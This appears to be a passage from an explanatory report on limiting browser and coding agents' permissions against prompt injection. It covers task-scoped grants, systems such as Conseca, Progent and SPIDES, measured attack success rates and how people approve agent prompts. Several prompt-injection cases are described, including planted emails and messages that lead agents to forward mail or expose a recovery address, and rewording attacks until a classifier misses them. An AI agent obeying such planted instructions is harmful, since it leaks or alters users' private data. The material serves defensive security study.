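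### Exposure and clicks in a worked example

A rough calculation shows what a narrower grant gains and costs. Imagine that the user is logged in to 40 sites. The train booking takes 20 minutes, uses three of them and involves six moves between origins. Exposure can be defined as:

```
exposure = reachable sites × minutes
```

| Arrangement | Reachable sites | Minutes | Exposure in site-minutes | Clicks to give permission |
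|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access over an eight-hour day | 40 | 480 | 19,200 | 0 after installation |
| One grant for the task | 3 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| A new grant at each origin | 1 | 20 | 20 | 7 |

The task grant reduces exposure by the full factor of 320 if an attacker takes over the agent's software through a malicious update, because that attacker can use it all day. A prompt injection works only while the agent is running. During those 20 minutes, standing access gives 40 × 20 = 800 site-minutes, so the task grant reduces exposure by a factor of about 13.

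Asking at each origin reduces exposure further, from 60 site-minutes to 20, but takes seven clicks instead of one. The user clicks once at the start and once after each move. The browser could instead ask once per site and keep each grant until the task ends, which takes three clicks. If the agent divides its time into seven equal visits and reaches all three sites in the first three, exposure is about 51 site-minutes, only slightly less than with a single grant for the task.

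This measure treats every site as equally sensitive. If the task used a weather site instead of webmail, the exposure would still be 60, although an attacker can do far more with an inbox. It also ignores what the agent may do on each site, so reading a bank balance counts the same as transferring the money. Shortening the time doesn't reduce the danger proportionally, since a hijacked agent might need only a minute to forward an email. The measure also leaves out sites where the user has no account, even though an attacker could use one to receive stolen data.

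### Permissions written for one task

Someone has to write the list of permissions for a task grant. Companies usually give employees permissions by role, because nobody could change them for every piece of work. But *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the permissions as the user assigns the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying an agent's permissions to its current task rather than to its lasting identity.

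Users don't have to write the permissions themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 research systems that support different permissions for different users. Five of them predict the permissions from context, such as the user's request. In six others, the user writes rules in ordinary language.

If a model writes the permissions, an attacker must not be able to influence it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) addresses this with a system called Conseca, in which a separate model writes the rules before the agent reads any untrusted text. This model receives the user's request and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as a list of known email addresses. Ordinary code then checks every action against the rules. For a request to answer urgent work emails, one set of rules allowed the agent to send messages only to work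 addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and did not allow it to delete anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 file and email tasks on a Linux computer. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any rules, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed rule against all changes. They also planted an email asking the reader to forward messages about security problems. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. No list of permissions can help much with a request like that, because the user has asked the agent to follow other people's instructions.

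*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that a hijacked agent could also work out what Conseca is likely to allow, then reach a harmful goal through a series of actions that each look harmless.

Conseca's prototype controls commands on a computer. Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, works in Chrome and comes closer to an `activeTab` grant for a whole task:

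1. A model reads only the user's instruction and predicts which sites the task needs.
2. For each site, the model chooses from a published list of permissions, such as viewing a shopping cart or spending up to $50.
3. The user reviews the choice and can change it.
4. The permissions then stay fixed unless the user changes them, and a browser extension checks the agent's network requests against them.

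Because ceLLMate checks requests instead of clicks, it can distinguish an order from a search. Both may start with a click, but the shop receives a different request for each. Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, directly, to test whether the limits would hold if an attacker had full control of the agent. They set ceLLMate to allow reading and writing comments on reported problems, and it blocked all 12 attacks. It couldn't have stopped a harmful comment, since commenting was allowed.

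The three models tested with ceLLMate predicted the right sites in at least 93% of cases, and in at least 99% when the task needed two or three sites. However, the test instructions named the sites. ceLLMate refuses any access for "purchase a coffee maker" because the user hasn't said where to buy it. It would also refuse the request for a cheaper electricity supplier. The high accuracy therefore shows that models can pick out the sites a user mentions, which is much easier than deciding which sites an open-ended task needs.

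Websites could also check the agent's actions. In a second set of tests, Hossen recorded what the user's task authorised before the agent started, and the website compared each approval with that record. The note misled the agents in all 70 attack runs, but the website rejected every resulting request. It accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for the approval. For this to work outside a test, the browser would need a trustworthy way to send the user's task to the website.

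Even a perfect model wouldn't always find a single correct list. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks, more than one set of permissions was minimal, and the sets allowed different operations. The principle of least privilege doesn't determine which set to choose, so the choice depends on which extra operations the user would mind least.

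### When the task grows

An agent may learn halfway through a task that it needs more access. Suppose the conference email says that attendees must register on another site before they book. If the browser fixed the list of allowed sites at the start, the list won't include that one. But if the agent can add any site that an email mentions, an attacker can get a site onto the list by sending an email.

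Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, handle this by treating additions and removals differently. A model writes the first set of permissions from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. A program that checks logical formulas then compares the old and new permissions. If *A(P)* is the set of actions that permissions *P* allow, and *P′* is the proposed replacement, the change takes effect automatically only if:

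```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Progent needs approval to change an agent's permissions unless the new permissions allow nothing that the old ones didn't. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. One item is to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, a messaging service, so the agent needs approval to read the mail and post the summary. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically removes the agent's permission to message anyone else. If a malicious email then tells the agent to forward the inbox, any resulting request for permission to send email also needs approval.

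On AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even though the researchers automatically approved every addition to the agent's permissions. The initial permissions alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial permissions and each addition, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the changes were additions, so the reviewer had little to do. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and tools with clear names such as "send email", which are easier to describe in rules than a browser agent's clicks.

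Follow-up requests raise a similar problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that only needs to read one project, then gets a second task that requires changing the code. If the user gives it broad access at the start to avoid interruptions, the first task runs with permissions it doesn't need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) suggests, as one option, clearing the agent's context and working out new permissions for each request. For the train booking, this would also clear the emails from the agent's history, but the agent might have to read some of them again if the user then asked it to book a hotel.

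Users may also want to take permissions back. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems clearly let people change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

### How often attacks succeed

The value of a narrow grant depends partly on how often attackers hijack an agent. Recent results vary widely. In Anthropic's own tests, the attack success rate was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.

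Wang and colleagues got much worse results from other products in the first half of 2026. In their tests, a user worked with private data on one site, such as a bank or an airline, and then asked the agent for help on a second site where an attacker had planted instructions. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, copied the private data into the second site in 99 of 150 runs. Perplexity Comet did so in 92 of 150 when it ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.

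These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the products, models and attacks were different. Wang and colleagues also gave the agent the private data beforehand, so the attacker didn't have to make the agent open another site. Nobody knows how often people meet such attacks in ordinary browsing. Together, the results suggest that strong protection is possible, but that users couldn't rely on every product to provide it.

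A site limit reduces what a fooled model can do, though the model is just as easy to fool. If Fable 5 faced 1,000 attacks like the ones in Anthropic's tests, about three would succeed, whether it had access to 40 sites or three. With a task grant, each of those three attackers could reach only the sites in that task, but those could include the user's inbox. A malicious page on the rail company's site might send the agent back to the webmail to look for password-reset links, and the task grant would allow it. Asking the user for approval at each origin might not help either, because the user would already have approved several trips to the webmail.

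An attack can also stay within one site. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SOPGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues that prompts the user before data moves from one origin to another. The attack was a private message on a social network with instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard never prompted the user, since the address stayed on the same site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

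They also tested SOPGuard when the model doesn't resist the attack. In most of their 56 attack scenarios, once the model had read the attacker's text, the researchers replaced its choices with the attacker's. Between 53% and 73% of attacks got past SOPGuard, depending on the model. A real attacker should succeed far less often against a well-trained model, but the test shows how much protection remains after the model has failed.

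### How people respond to agents' requests

A task grant also relies on people reading what they approve. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, which ask before they run commands or change files, so it may not apply exactly to requests for access to websites.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that people are careless. More worryingly, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 disguised dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

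People seem to take plans more seriously. According to the same summary, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Some presumably just wanted the work done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that they read plans, which favours one approval at the start of a task over a prompt at every new site.

People may also overestimate how carefully they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of those surveyed believed they read the requests carefully. One participant said there was "no way" to go through them all.

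Unclear requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which coding agents affected people's files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, a shopper asked to approve a visit to an unfamiliar payment company's site could read the address and still not know whether the shop uses that company.

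Experienced users may supervise agents differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. This approach is sensible when the user is watching the agent, but it offers no protection when the agent runs in the background.

### The case for broader access with checks on actions

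If attacks can stay within a permitted site and users approve almost everything, it might be better to give the agent broad access and check what it does. Some tasks need broad access anyway. An agent comparing electricity suppliers can't list the sites it will need in advance, and asking about each one would train the user to click "Allow".

Automated checks can also do better than people. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the human testers saw (937 of 1,053), and it didn't get worse as the session went on. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was making automatic checks the default. But OpenAI has moved in the same direction. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews any action that would take a coding agent outside its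 restricted workspace.

Zverev and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to site limits. They argue that the boundary between sites doesn't match the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Of the 56 ordinary tasks in their test, 22 required the agent to move information from one site to another. In one, the agent had to check a discount on a pair of speakers by looking them up on a second site. SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs of this task, although the agent was only copying the product's name.

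Their own system, SPIDES, tracks information instead. Websites label the parts of each page to show whether their operators vouch for the text and who may see it. SPIDES gives the main model placeholders in place of private details and text by strangers. The model can request the hidden text, but SPIDES then treats everything the model does afterwards as possibly influenced by it. For instance, if the model has read a stranger's review, it needs the user's approval to click anything on a site where the user might have an account.

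SPIDES stopped every attack in the test, including the one on the social network. It completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. It cost roughly twice as much to run as an agent without protection. The security result depends on websites labeling their pages correctly and users never approving a request they should refuse. Few users would meet the second condition if they behaved like the testers who missed 86% of the dangerous commands. SPIDES also starts with a list of sites the user trusts, so users still have to decide which sites to trust.

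An attacker can get past a check that relies on a model's judgement, such as a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands, by rewording the attack until one version gets through. Rewording doesn't help against a site limit that the browser enforces.

The train booking could use both approaches. The user would approve the webmail, rail and calendar sites with one click, and an automatic check would review the agent's actions there. The browser would ask again only if the agent needed a fourth site. For the electricity search, the agent could read suppliers' public sites in a browser profile without the user's logins. It would need a grant only when it was ready to open an account with a supplier.
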